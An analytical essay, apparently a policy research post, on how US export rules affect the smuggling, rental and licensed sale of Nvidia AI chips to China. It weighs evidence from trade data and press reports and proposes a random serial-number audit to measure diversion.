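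The record so far on whether new requirements have reduced this trade is discouraging. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he promised tighter rules, Fortune (2025) reported. Effective monitoring should have shrunk the trade in expensive servers from Malaysia to China, but their average value rose sharply in 2026. This may only show that Malaysia did too little to carry out the monitoring it was asked to do.

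Buyers also react before a rule takes effect. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion in computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The Diffusion Rule's caps were due to take effect in May, so some customers were probably stocking up. Others were filling new data centers or hurrying to avoid tariffs, and smugglers may have bought some of the servers. If buyers order early to beat a deadline, trade will drop afterward even if the rule has no effect.

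The same problem will affect the figures for late 2026. Shipments already on their way on November 19 can be completed until December 21. Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Exports to those countries will almost certainly fall this winter, but the drop will include servers meant for banks and universities rather than Chinese customers.

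### Delayed and canceled cloud business

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Renting a B300 in the US at $7.19 an hour costs about $63,000 a year, so this sum would rent about 200,000 B300s for one year or 67,000 for three.

This is the clearest sign that the rule has changed behavior. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. But most of the lost business was probably legal when the companies agreed to it, so the figure is some evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, but very little evidence about smuggling.

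It also overstates the lasting effect if much of the business is only delayed. With the February deadline still ahead, a sensible data center operator would wait to sign new contracts until it knows whether it will get a license. Some cancellations may have come from Nvidia's own restrictions or from lenders who were already worried about these projects.

The rule could increase smuggling for a while, even as it reduces chip rentals by Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale after BIS announced the rule. An operator rushing to sell may not check the buyer carefully, and a chip that a Chinese company used to rent legally in Malaysia could end up in Shenzhen.

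### Do licensed sales reduce smuggling?

Supporters of H200 exports argue that Chinese companies will stop buying from smugglers if they can buy legally. The US ban on H20 exports offers some evidence for this. Smuggling rose when the ban began, and Epoch AI found that gray-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted it in July 2025. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether the smugglers' business recovered.

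The usual reply, that smugglers mostly carry newer chips that no license covers, fits 2025 better than 2024. In 2024, about 83 percent of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, by Epoch AI's estimate. In 2025, Blackwell chips made up about half of smuggled chips and, because each has more than twice the computing power of an H200, about 70 percent of the smuggled computing power.

Licensed H200s could have replaced at most about 140,000 of the chips smuggled in 2025. But the cap allows roughly 890,000 H200 equivalents, more than six for each smuggled chip they could have replaced. The policy might well reduce the number of diverted chips, but China would end up with much more computing power.

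The year 2026 was a poor test because few licensed chips arrived. Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had arrived by early November, and Nvidia's revenue suggests about 89,000. Buyers were willing to pay $3 million for a B300 server, which suggests that legal chips were scarce. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the same money would buy 111 H200s, with about six times the computing power of eight B200s. Some buyers may need Blackwell chips for technical reasons, but many would surely have taken H200s if Beijing had allowed the imports.

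Legal sales can also make smuggling harder to detect. If China has no legal H200s, every H200 there is evidence of a violation. Once tens of thousands are there legally, an investigator who sees one needs its serial number and the delivery records to know whether someone smuggled it. Caijing also describes intermediaries that obtain B300s through approved companies on Nvidia's "white list" and then move them to China. These problems are a reason to keep good records of licensed chips, but they don't show that licensing increases smuggling overall.

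### Where the buyers go instead

A company that can't get smuggled chips may rent chips instead. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent, and other customers rent most of it. But even 5 percent of it would be 450,000 H100 equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

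Smuggling and rental also overlap. One investor told Caijing that her data center in Guizhou, in southwestern China, rents 64 B300 servers and hundreds of older ones to a large internet company. If a foreign data center turns away a Chinese customer, the customer may rent smuggled chips in China instead, which could be one reason rental prices there rose.

Buyers also move between countries. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company that took its training data to Malaysia on hard drives and rented servers there through a Singapore subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data center asked the company to register locally to avoid scrutiny. An official in Singapore would have seen one fewer suspicious customer, but the company was still using the same kind of servers in Malaysia. BIS's five-country license requirement makes such moves harder within the region, but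 Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. They also believe the United States is the largest source of reexported chips.

The third alternative is Chinese chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets toward them, 方 reported, citing Reuters. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 of its 910C chips in 2025, equal to about 500,000 H100s. That is about as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in that year. However, Huawei relied on a stockpile of parts that TSMC had made in violation of the controls, so it can't easily repeat that output. Epoch AI also expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

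These alternatives cost more or work less well, or buyers would have chosen them already. Better visibility therefore probably reduces Chinese computing power, but by less than the chips it keeps from smugglers would have added, and nobody has measured how much less.

### Data that would settle the question

Most of the missing information exists, but different companies and governments hold it.

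| Data | Who holds them | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and delivery addresses | Nvidia and the server makers | Which buyers received which chips |
| Reports from chips in use | Nvidia, for the cloud companies it tracks | Which chips never came online |
| Computing power rented, by the customer's parent company | Cloud companies | Whether buyers switch from smuggling to rental |
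| Server imports by model and seller | Chinese customs | How many restricted chips enter openly |
| Results of end-use checks by date and country | BIS | Whether violations become rarer after a new rule |

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. ChinaTalk argues that the government can't know how China uses this computing power without information on cloud customers, and hopes that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

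A random audit would measure diversion better than any of these records alone. BIS's existing checks can't provide a total, because they target suspicious shipments. Suppose Nvidia and the server makers listed 60,000 servers delivered to Southeast Asia, and officials picked 1,000 serial numbers at random and looked for those servers. If 50 were missing, then about 5 percent of all the servers, or 3,000, would probably be missing, with a margin of error of around 800. The margin would be wider in practice, because a smuggler tends to take many servers from one site. It would still be far narrower than Epoch AI's range, whose upper end is more than five times its lower end. Repeating the audit a year after a new rule would show whether the missing share had changed, if inspectors could tell a real server from a replica.
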